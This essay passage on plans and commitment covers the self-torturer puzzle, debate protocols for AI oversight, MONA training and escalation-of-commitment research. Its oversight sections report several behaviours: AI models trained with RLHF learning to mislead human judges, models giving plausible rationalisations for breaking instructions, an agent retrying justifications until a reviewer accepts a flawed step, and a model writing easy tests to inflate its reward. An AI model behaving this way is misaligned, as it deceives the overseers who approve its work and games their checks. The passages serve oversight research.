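Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always follow the policy it now thinks was best from the start and also always be safe from this kind of exploitation. They also define an agent that is open-minded except when that would let others exploit it. In this game, this agent keeps daring and crashes into reckless opponents. Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that others can exploit, because when reckless opponents are common enough, avoiding a crash is worth losing 1 to a bluff.

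A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that an open-minded agent gives up nothing in expectation, according to the probabilities it now believes it should have started with. This is convincing only if the agent can set those probabilities well, and Macé and colleagues leave open how it should do so. An opponent who can influence which possibilities the agent thinks of might also influence how likely they seem to it.

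Open-mindedness helps only with commitments that exist in the agent's own policy, because the agent can switch only to policies that fit what it has already done. If Alice has thrown out her steering wheel, being open-minded won't help her. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might also choose to become closed-minded if other agents could predict a fixed policy more easily, which would make its commitments more effective. The pressure to commit early would then push the agent to give up its ability to reconsider.

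## How can good reasons for each step add up to a bad plan?

An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step can still reach an outcome it never wanted, because it may find a good reason to continue each time. A *local justification* is a reason to take the next step of a plan, taking the earlier steps as given. It can leave out drawbacks that become serious only when added together, and checking steps one at a time can miss an error in the plan as a whole. An agent can also learn to offer whatever justification its overseer finds convincing.

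### The self-torturer

The best-known example comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). A man wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, numbered 0 to 1,000. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, each setting raises the current too slightly for him to feel the difference from the one before, but some of the high settings are excruciating. Once a week he can try all the settings, then return to his own and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down.

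Every week he has the same good reason to move up, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always acts on it, he reaches setting 1,000 with $10 million, but in so much pain that he would give all the money back to return to 0.

His preferences are *intransitive*, which means they form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. No ranking of the settings from best to worst fits all these preferences.

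Momentum in the five-stage plan came from money already spent, which made finishing cheaper. The self-torturer, by contrast, has no half-finished project, learns nothing new along the way, and is right about how each step will feel. Quinn thought most people were like the self-torturer in some respect. For example, one more bite of food gives pleasure and makes no visible difference to a person's figure, but many bites together make a visible difference.

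### Is one of the steps a mistake?

Standard rational choice theory requires transitive preferences, so its defenders reply that at least one of the steps must be a mistake. Suppose the self-torturer would want more than $10 million to live at setting 1,000. If the harm at that setting is the sum of the harms from the 1,000 steps, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one step isn't worth taking.

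This reply has to explain how a step can do harm that nobody feels. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss an answer from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Suppose the self-torturer tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. He describes the lowest and highest settings differently, so how often he uses each description must change somewhere between one setting and the next. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96%. That difference is evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more on average, and he should count the extra pain as a harm.

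Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* gives a version with exact values. Each setting adds 5 to the value of the money and increases the badness of the pain by about a third. The figures below follow from his formula.

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
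| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 12 | 60 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 305.4 | −205.4 |

An agent that weighs each step correctly will stop at setting 10, because the next step would bring 5 in money and 5.8 in pain. It doesn't need to think about the series as a whole. Moderate errors do little harm. If the agent counted only half of the added pain, it would stop at 12 and still end up with 29. The ruinous mistake is to round each small increase in pain down to zero, because then the agent never stops.

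Real preferences are rarely this exact, which Elson thinks is why the puzzle seems so hard. He compares it to the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if that were always true, five grains would still be a heap. Most theories of vagueness conclude that one grain does sometimes make the difference, although which grain is indeterminate or impossible to know. Elson says that the claim that one more step is always worth taking is likewise false somewhere in a blurred middle range. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in that range, even though no point in it is clearly the best.

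The same structure can make an agent wait too long. Elson borrows a case from Richard Tuck in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone never seems to make the difference between having a cairn and not having one, so he always has a reason to start a little later. In Elson's version with exact numbers, the cairn needs 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and there are 10 hours of daylight, so the shepherd can watch television for two and a half hours before he must begin. If there is no exact number of stones that makes a cairn, he may go from having plenty of time to having too little without noticing any moment at which he had to start.

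Elson's account covers steps that are slightly but noticeably worse than the ones before. He admits it doesn't settle Quinn's original case. If a step really makes no difference to how the self-torturer feels, it is hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000 for it.

### Judging the series

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that any particular step has to be a mistake. In one of their arguments, a smoker enjoys each cigarette but thinks that no amount of smoking is worth an early death. Suppose each cigarette independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer. A single cigarette is then almost harmless, but smoking 20 a day for 27 years gives an 86% chance of fatal cancer. The smoker faces the same trade every time, so the risk of the next cigarette never starts to outweigh its pleasure. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that standard theory therefore allows a person with stable preferences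 to smoke either every cigarette or none. This would make someone who smokes a few and then quits irrational, which they find implausible.

That verdict is less awkward for an agent that repeatedly risks an irreversible disaster than it is for smokers. If a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and the agent expects to take 1,000 such steps, the total chance is 63%. The agent can put a number on how bad the disaster would be and subtract a thousandth of it from the value of each step. If the first step isn't worth taking after that, neither are the rest. The number may be hard to set, but an agent that has one can't accept every step and then object to the total risk.

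Their other argument compares the series with a single offer. Barry has chronic back pain, about as bad as the pain from a middling setting on the device. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows there will be no second offer. Accepting seems quite rational. But if the self-torturer's step at that level of pain was a mistake because of the pain it added, Barry's injection should be a mistake too. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the same step can be fine on its own and still belong to an irrational series.

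They call this *top-down irrationality* and think it is common because most projects are vague. Someone writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish, but if they always read one more, they will never write the book. The project requires them to write enough over the whole period. It permits them to write when they would rather read, but never requires them to write at any particular moment. Similarly, the self-torturer's wish for a life without much pain permits him to stop at any of several settings and requires only that he stop in time.

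Bratman proposed a firmer solution, in which the self-torturer picks a setting in advance, say 25, and keeps to it because he expects that he would otherwise go all the way to the highest setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational agent could go on to 26, stop there and be glad of the extra money. They note that people who take a break from an important memo usually return to work in time without having decided exactly when. However, they accept that someone who can stop only at a planned point should plan one.

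For an agent whose self-control is in doubt, that exception matters more than the rule. An overseer can easily check whether the agent has gone past 25, but it is much harder to check whether the agent will stop at some acceptable point, and the overseer may find out only when it has gone too far. A fixed limit on the total will sometimes cost a little money, as Tenenbaum and Raffman say, but it does not rely on anybody recognising the right moment to stop.

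Any such limit requires a record of the earlier steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer with amnesia who, at each step, has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks an accident caused his pain and has no reason to expect further offers. He seems rational at every step even though he ends in agony. A reviewer who approves one request at a time, without seeing the earlier requests or knowing how many will follow, is in much the same position.

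### Why checking the steps does not check the plan

Suppose a plan works only if all 100 of its steps are sound. If each step has a 99% chance of being sound and errors are independent, the chance that they are all sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reviewer could correctly judge each step to be almost certainly sound and still approve a plan that will probably fail.

| Chance that each step is sound | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
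|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small spot check helps very little. If a reviewer examines 10 of the 100 steps and finds them all sound, the chance that the whole plan is sound rises only from 37% to 40%. Even if the reviewer examined 50 steps and found them all sound, the chance would rise only to about 61%.

The figure of 37% assumes that the steps fail independently. If all the steps rest on one shared assumption and fail together, the plan is sound 99% of the time. If exactly one step is wrong each time, the plan always fails, even though each step is still 99% reliable. A reviewer who knows how reliable each step is can therefore infer almost nothing about the plan without also knowing how the errors are related.

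A plan's chance of success also depends on how many errors it can survive. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, a plan that still works with up to three flawed steps succeeds about 98% of the time. Making a plan tolerate errors can be much easier than making every step ten times as reliable.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The argument for a plan may also be too long for a person to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems in such cases. Two AI systems argue over an answer. One breaks its argument into parts, the other challenges a part, and they keep breaking that part down until a human judge can decide a single small claim. Irving and his colleagues hoped the judge could trust a huge argument after seeing only a small piece of it, because the opposing debater would challenge the weakest part.

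Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested this with human debaters and judges, using physics questions. They fixed several problems with the rules but couldn't fix one, which they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew where the error was, so the honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being flawed.

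They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller primes that nobody can find. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that these prime factors exist, but the test does not reveal them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without making progress on finding the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, almost every piece the judge examines will contain no factor, as claimed.

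A judge might see through this example, because proving that the test works is clearly easier than finding the factors. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could not find a comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Honest arguments were also long, and many depended on every part being right. Two had each grown to around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about the smallest claims to decide correctly between the debaters, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

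An honest debater can't always solve this problem by explaining how it reached its answer. An expert may rely on concepts and intuitions formed over years, and may have to construct a much longer argument for a lay judge. Being good at finding the answer doesn't necessarily help the expert find an error in that argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. This limits what an overseer can learn by asking an AI system to justify a long plan, even if another system of equal ability is looking for flaws in it.

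### Prover-estimator debate

A later form of debate removes the need to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, argues for an answer. The estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities. After Alice has answered the question and Bob has estimated how likely the answer is to be yes, each round works as follows:

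1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how their errors go together.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the next round examines it.

Bob's error is the gap between his probability for a claim and the answer implied by his estimates for its parts or, in the final round, a human judgement. Alice gains in proportion to that error if she correctly said which way he was wrong, and loses the same amount if she got the direction wrong.

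Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and add that exactly one is false. His estimates imply that her argument fails. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level down, his error falls to about a hundredth. She can't gain much, because she would have to know something about the flaw that Bob's probabilities leave out.

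Code review works similarly. A reviewer may suspect that a long program contains a bug without being able to point to it. The reviewer would lose an ordinary debate, but here they can assign low probabilities to the programmer's claims. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to show that the program probably works even if some tests are unreliable.

But Bob could use the same doubts against an honest argument. If 100 true steps all have to be right, he can give each a 1% chance of being wrong and say that exactly one is. He then rejects the whole argument while being only slightly wrong about each step, so Alice gains little by exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most:

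ρ × ε

For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% error rate in each step can make the conclusion wrong every time. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those positive studies to change the conclusion that most studies are positive, so ρ is only 4. An argument from many pieces of evidence can be far more stable than a chain of the same length.

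The proof also assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim her honest argument uses, that Bob can draw on the same abilities as Alice and has somewhat more computation, and that the human judgements at the end are correct. Under these conditions, an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average reward whatever Bob does, while an Alice who always gives the wrong answer can expect almost no reward.

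The minimum reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256. Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice's reward well below this, so his estimates must be very precise. Each extra level divides the minimum reward by four and multiplies the proof's limit on Bob's computation by at least 16. Each extra subclaim per level multiplies that limit by at least eight. The method is therefore practical only when arguments are stable and each claim has few subclaims.

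The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from unstable false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as erring on the side of safety. But it means that an excellent plan will fail the test if every step has to go right and Alice can't find a more stable argument for it. How often real decisions have stable arguments is still an open question.

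An early version of the paper's main theorem defined stability incorrectly. It used the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of the probability of each subclaim alone. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error.

### When an agent learns which reasons work

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents. They become less reliable if an agent gains by getting its steps approved, because it may find steps that fool whoever approves them, just as a search for high scores can find plans that fool the evaluator.

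Suppose 1% of proposed steps are flawed, and a reviewer accepts every sound step but only one in ten flawed ones. If the agent replaces each rejected step with a sound one, a 100-step plan is sound about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without the reviewer. But suppose the agent can instead resubmit a rejected step with a new justification, up to ten attempts in all, and each attempt at a flawed step has an independent one in ten chance of being accepted. Then 65% of the flawed steps get through, and the plan is sound only about 52% of the time. The reviewer is as careful as before, and the agent can produce this result without intending to deceive anyone, just by retrying until a justification is accepted.

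Training can have a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever earns approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models that are now old. They trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. Judges with a whole day might have caught more of the errors, but an overseer who has to approve hundreds of steps will not have a day for each.

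A model may also produce justifications for its own conduct. Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained models in simple settings where rewards encouraged an unwanted habit, then gave them instructions that conflicted with it. The models often followed the habit anyway. In their written reasoning, they gave plausible grounds for breaking the instructions and played down the possible harm, much as people do when they justify their own behaviour. Most leading reasoning models could recognise this when they read it, but smaller models used as judges missed some cases and occasionally accepted the reasoning as correct.

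This makes written reasoning weaker evidence about why an agent took a step. It is still useful, since a capable judge could usually see the problem. The danger is greatest when the judge is much less capable than the agent, which may well happen when an organisation wants a cheap check on every step of a long plan.

### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Another way to reduce the problem is to change what an agent can gain from preparing the ground for later steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an early action if high rewards follow it, even if nobody understands why it helped. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that breaks this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods give a step credit as follows:

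ordinary training: reward for this step + rewards for later steps
MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The agent learns to do well only on the present step. The overseer approves each step according to how useful it seems likely to be for the rest of the task, and must predict this without waiting to see which steps lead to high rewards.

Suppose an agent running a construction project can sign a contract early. Signing reduces the agent's reward by 1 now but makes the project very hard to cancel, which increases its later rewards by 20. Ordinary training gives signing a credit of 19, so the agent learns to sign. Under MONA, the credit is −1 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer sees no benefit in signing early, the agent learns not to sign, even if the overseer never notices that the contract would have entrenched the project.

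In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward went up while its programs got worse. MONA training gave the model credit for its tests based only on how good they looked to an overseer, regardless of whether its program later passed them. This removed the incentive to make the tests easy, and the programs improved.

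MONA still depends on good judgement about single steps. An agent can still gain from a step that misleads the overseer immediately, and an overseer who considers each of the self-torturer's moves alone would approve them all. The method also lowers performance when the agent could have found a good long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. A chess player trained this way would have no incentive to sacrifice a piece unless its overseer could see the point of it.

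## Why do people and organisations carry on with failing plans?

People may persist with a failing plan because they want to justify having chosen it, or because finishing it really is the best option left. The two are hard to tell apart in real cases. In July 1965 George Ball, a senior official at the US State Department, warned President Lyndon Johnson that once American casualties in Vietnam were heavy, the war would be almost impossible to leave without humiliation. He thought humiliation was the more likely outcome even if the country stayed and suffered terrible losses. Anyone can find mistakes in a disaster afterwards, so what followed does not prove that leaders get trapped by their own decisions. Psychologists therefore turned to experiments in which everyone sees the same facts and only some people are responsible for the original choice.

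### Staw's experiment

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) began this research with an experiment in which 240 business students played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had an extra $10 million for development, which could go to either consumer or industrial products but not both. Half of the students made this choice themselves, and the others learned that a different executive had already made it.

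The students then saw results for the next five years. For half of each group, the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and for the rest, the reverse. Each student then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the division chosen the first time.

| Who made the first choice | Chosen division did well | Chosen division did badly |
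|---|---|---|
| The student | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Another executive | 8.4 | 9.4 |

Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about two-thirds of the new money. That alone doesn't prove bias, since a struggling division might need the money more. But they gave it $3.6 million more than students who saw the same bad results without having made the choice. After good results, the difference was only $0.8 million. Staw argued that people invest more in a failing choice to show that it was right all along.

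### Does the effect replicate?

The closest published replication did not reproduce Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to 425 people and analysed the 365 who had neither rushed through it nor taken far too long. Participants gave more money to the previously chosen division if it had done well. Being responsible for the earlier choice had an estimated effect close to zero, both overall and after bad results in particular. People who were better with numbers, or more inclined to check their first intuition, behaved much like everyone else.

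The paper describes its finding about good and bad results as consistent with Staw's, but the two findings are opposite. The students in Staw's study gave more money to divisions that had done badly.

Białek and colleagues left out one step that may matter. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. The replication dropped this because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it, and because writing a justification could help people remember the information. But if people escalate to defend themselves, writing down their reasons may be what gives them something to defend. The experiment was also less sensitive than its sample size suggests. With about 90 people in each of the four groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting Staw's pattern only if the effect of responsibility differed between good and bad results by about 0.6 standard deviations. Carelessness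 among participants is a less likely explanation, since only 11% took the easy option of splitting the money equally.

Doubts about the effect go back much further. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only the condition in which Staw had found escalation, where participants were responsible for an earlier decision that had turned out badly, and found none. Some participants cut the failing division's share, including those who tend to dwell on threats and those who think events are mostly outside their control. People with the opposite traits divided the money about equally. Białek and colleagues list other mixed results. A 1994 study found escalation in simulated management decisions, a 1993 study found none in marketing, and a 2017 study found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

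More recent attempts haven't settled the matter. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public record of replications. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for Staw's experiment, lists the Polish study as a failed replication. The only other replication listed, by Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in 2022, examined whether handing the decision to a new person reduces escalation, and FORRT classes its result as mixed. Both labels are based on the papers' abstracts. Researchers who had registered their plans in advance reported "partial support" for Staw in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025).

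The evidence is better for the broader claim that past spending affects behaviour. In one field experiment, theatregoers who had paid more for a season ticket went to more plays over the next six months than those who had received a discount, although all the tickets covered the same performances. Researchers who pooled 98 measurements of such sunk-cost effects found clear evidence for them. The size of the effect depended on whether people were deciding to use something they had already bought or to put more into an unfinished project. However, Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment whose participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse in real decisions.

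Responsibility is one of many causes that researchers have proposed. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) noted in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* that few people had systematically compared these explanations in more than 35 years of research, so they did so in a meta-analysis. The amount already spent may not be the most important cause, even though the sunk-cost effect is named after it. In five experiments, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separately varied how much a project had cost and how close it was to completion. Participants were much more willing to continue when the project was nearly finished, but the money already spent had almost no effect.

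### Bias or good sense?

Conlon and Garland's result counts against the view that all persistence is a bias. A nearly finished project usually costs less to finish, so a preference for completing it can be correct, as it was in the five-stage example. To show bias, experimenters have to tell people how much remains to be spent and what the finished project will be worth, and then find that people continue even when the remaining cost exceeds that value.

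Staw's design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same facts, but people can still draw different conclusions. Suppose a manager who chose project A was 70% confident that it was better than project B, while her replacement starts at 50%. Project A then produces bad results, which are twice as likely if it is the worse project. The manager's confidence should fall to 54% and the replacement's to 33%. The manager will stay with A and the replacement will switch, although both have reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs.

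Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made a similar argument in 2009. People who choose a project usually preferred it to the alternative, whereas people who inherit one may have preferred the alternative. The responsibility effect could therefore come from a difference in preferences instead of a need for self-justification. The manager's persistence would still be unwise if her 70% reflected only her enthusiasm, because she should have discounted it. But the mistake would have been in her first estimate, and telling her to ignore sunk costs would not correct it.

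Past spending can also distort people's estimates of a project's future benefits. In questionnaire studies, people who had already put money into a project thought it more likely to succeed than people who had not. Such a person might compare future benefits with future costs, as the rule for stopping requires, and still carry on because they overestimate the benefits. An auditor would miss this error if they checked only the reasoning and not the estimates.

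Continuing can also be good for the person who makes the decision and bad for the organisation. Suppose finishing a project would cost a company 30 more and has a 20% chance of returning 100. The company should stop, because it would lose 10 on average by continuing. But if the manager stops the project, the damage to her reputation is certain, and amounts to a loss of 5 for her. If she continues, there is an 80% chance that the project fails and she loses 6, so her expected loss is only 4.8. She therefore continues, which is the better choice for her.

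Other people do reward persistence. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants that observers placed more trust in decision-makers who escalated their commitment than in those who didn't. This trust was partly justified, because the people who escalated also turned out to be more trustworthy. Someone who sticks to a losing investment may also keep promises, and Bratman counted this kind of reliability among the benefits of stable plans. A company that punishes every case of escalation might therefore lose some of its most dependable managers, but it will fund a lot of failing projects if it admires perseverance.

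### What helps people to stop?

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people respond to bad news. Three worked best:

- making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who chose the project
- setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them
- judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

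The first and third would both help the manager whose reputation depends on the project. If nobody held an honest failure against her, she could stop without hurting her reputation and would have no reason to gamble on continuing. Judging her by results encourages her to continue, because admitting failure would give her a bad result that she can put off by keeping the project going. In the original experiment, making people answer for outcomes tended to increase escalation.

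The evidence for the popular advice to judge people on process has weakened. Later researchers copied the materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They again found none when they used more participants and stronger accountability.

The evidence for advance targets depends on who sets them. In a later experiment, managers had to decide whether to carry on with a new product. Committing to their own stopping rule did little good, because they struggled to work out where to set the limit. They also interpreted new information in ways that made the launch look more successful than it was. A well-informed rule set by somebody else reduced both this distortion and the escalation.

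A simple example shows why a manager would struggle. Suppose a good product sells an average of 100 units a quarter and a bad one sells 60, each with a standard deviation of 20. The company reviews sales every quarter for a year and drops the product if it misses the target even once.

| Quarterly target | Good products that survive the year | Bad products that survive the year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 0.06% |
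| 60 | 91% | 6% |

A target of 80, halfway between the two averages, is sensible for a single review, but over four reviews it eliminates half of the good products. Few bad products meet a target of 60 four times in a row, even though a bad product meets it half the time in any one review. Someone who has seen the stricter target eliminate a good product will be tempted to overrule it the next time, when the product may be bad.

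A company can also hand the decision to someone new. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank's commercial loans and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation when a borrower got into difficulty. But these measures started only when a loan officer downgraded the borrower's risk rating, so some officers avoided the downgrade and kept lending. An automatic trigger that the officer doesn't control, such as a missed payment, would be harder to avoid.

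Other remedies change how people see the choice. After a setback, people tend to see stopping as a certain loss and continuing as a chance to get back to zero. Suppose a firm has spent 50 on a project, and spending 20 more would give it a 25% chance of recovering the full 70. Stopping means a certain loss of 50, while continuing carries a 75% chance of losing 70, for an average loss of 52.5. Continuing is slightly worse on average, but many people take risks to avoid a certain loss. Now suppose the firm could put the same 20 into another project that would return 25. Stopping would then leave it 45 down instead of 50, and the gamble looks much less appealing. Northcraft and Neale (1986), in *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions*, found that people often ignore what else the money could do, and that pointing this out moves their decisions closer to the standard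 cost-benefit answer.

Planning to think carefully at a critical point may also help. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, people who made such a plan were less likely to stick with a failing course when new information arrived. Choosing a time to think takes less foresight than choosing a sales target, and the person can still respond to unexpected news.

Any of these remedies could also make people stop too soon. In a 2026 study of innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish persisting with a bad project from abandoning a good one, and find that the two errors affect later escalation differently. An organisation that counts only its failed projects will miss the second error, because a dropped product has no sales figures. An organisation can sometimes redirect a project instead of finishing or abandoning it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your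 Losses* counts a major redirection as de-escalation too, and a manager may find this easier to propose than abandonment.

### Why large projects overrun

The students in Staw's experiment spent a few minutes dividing imaginary money. Large construction projects take years, involve hundreds of decision-makers and cost billions, and they go wrong often enough for researchers to collect statistics on them.

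Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has assembled the best-known collection of data on cost overruns. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and his colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine out of ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28% after inflation. Rail projects overran by 45% on average and roads by 20%. The estimates had not improved in 70 years.

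Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) draws on a later database of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. The average cost overrun ranges from 1% for solar power to 238% for nuclear waste storage, with the Olympic Games second highest at 157%. These averages can mislead because a few very large overruns can raise them. Computer projects overran by 73% on average, but the 18% that went badly wrong had a mean overrun of 447%, so the others must have come in slightly under budget on average. A sponsor whose last five computer projects went well could therefore easily be unprepared for one that goes badly wrong.

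Flyvbjerg thinks that many of these projects go wrong before anyone starts building, because planners settle on one concept too early and stop looking for alternatives. He recommends long, careful planning followed by fast construction, because changing a drawing costs little, while a project under construction is exposed to every new problem that arises. In a 2010 paper on early lock-in in Dutch transport projects, Chantal Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that politicians often make the real decision well before the formal one, by announcing a project or letting the alternatives lapse. The formal appraisal then compares the favourite with options that nobody is seriously considering.

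In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". He advised starting to dig and making the hole so big that there was no choice but to find the money to fill it. The newcomer test can't detect this kind of deliberate momentum.

### Deception or selection?

Flyvbjerg argues that governments approve the projects with the most misleading estimates, a process he calls "survival of the unfittest". Governments compare proposals on paper, and a proposal looks better if its sponsor understates the costs and exaggerates the benefits. He attributes the errors partly to optimism and partly to deliberate misrepresentation. If they were honest mistakes, he argues, the estimates would fall on both sides of the true cost, and the errors would shrink as planners learned from experience.

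Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls – deception or selection?* (2013) that the first part of that argument leaves out the optimiser's curse. They showed that unbiased estimates lead to overruns on average whenever the estimates influence which projects go ahead.

Suppose a government considers many projects that would each bring benefits of 110 but cost 120, so it should reject them all. Its cost estimates are honest and average 120, with a standard deviation of 20. It approves any project with an estimate below 110, which is about 31% of them. The estimates for the approved projects average about 97, so these projects cost about 23% more than planned. An auditor who looks only at finished projects will see large, one-sided errors, although nobody lied. Projects whose estimates were too high never appear in the data, because the government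 turned them down.

Selection alone can therefore produce overruns as large as those Flyvbjerg found for roads, but that doesn't rule out deception. Martin Wachs interviewed planners in the 1980s who admitted adjusting forecasts because their clients or superiors wanted the project to go ahead. Selection also doesn't explain why governments failed to correct their estimates after 70 years of overruns, since honest planners could have noticed the pattern and added a margin.

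The cause of overruns matters for preventing them. Penalties for false forecasts may deter a dishonest sponsor, but they won't remove the bias that comes from choosing the lowest of many honest estimates. *Reference class forecasting*, which Flyvbjerg helped to introduce, works against both causes. Planners look up how far similar projects overran and adjust the new estimate accordingly. This adjustment resembles the shrinkage formula and has the same weakness when a project has few precedents.

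### A dispute over the figures

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised this research in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They argue that the famous figures come from a sample that doesn't represent transport projects in general, and that the evidence doesn't support the charge of lying. They think costs grow because a project's scope changes as the design develops and because engineers discover difficult ground once they start digging.

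They also object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the time of the formal decision to build, when the design may still be rough. Others measure from the price in the builder's contract, which is set later and is usually higher. If a project has a budget of 100 when the government approves it, a contract price of 130 and a final cost of 143, the overrun is 43% by the first measure and 10% by the second.

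Flyvbjerg and a large group of colleagues replied the same year in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*. They accuse Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui of mixing inconsistent baselines, using selectively sampled data and removing extreme cases that belong in the average. They accept that scope changes and difficult ground raise costs but deny that these are the root cause. Engineers often meet unexpected ground conditions, so a planner who leaves no allowance for them is too optimistic.

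Flyvbjerg has the better argument about the baseline for studying momentum. The contract price is useful for judging how well a builder controlled costs, but judging whether a government knew what it was committing itself to requires the estimate it had when it committed. By his own account of early lock-in, governments may be committed even before the formal decision, in which case his figures understate the problem. His critics are more convincing about motives. A gap between an estimate and the final cost shows that somebody was wrong, but other evidence, such as Wachs's interviews, is needed to show that they knew it.

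### How a technology becomes locked in

A society can become committed to an inferior option even if every individual chooses sensibly and nobody is trying to justify money already spent. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because it improves with use or more people make parts for it. Economists call this *increasing returns*.

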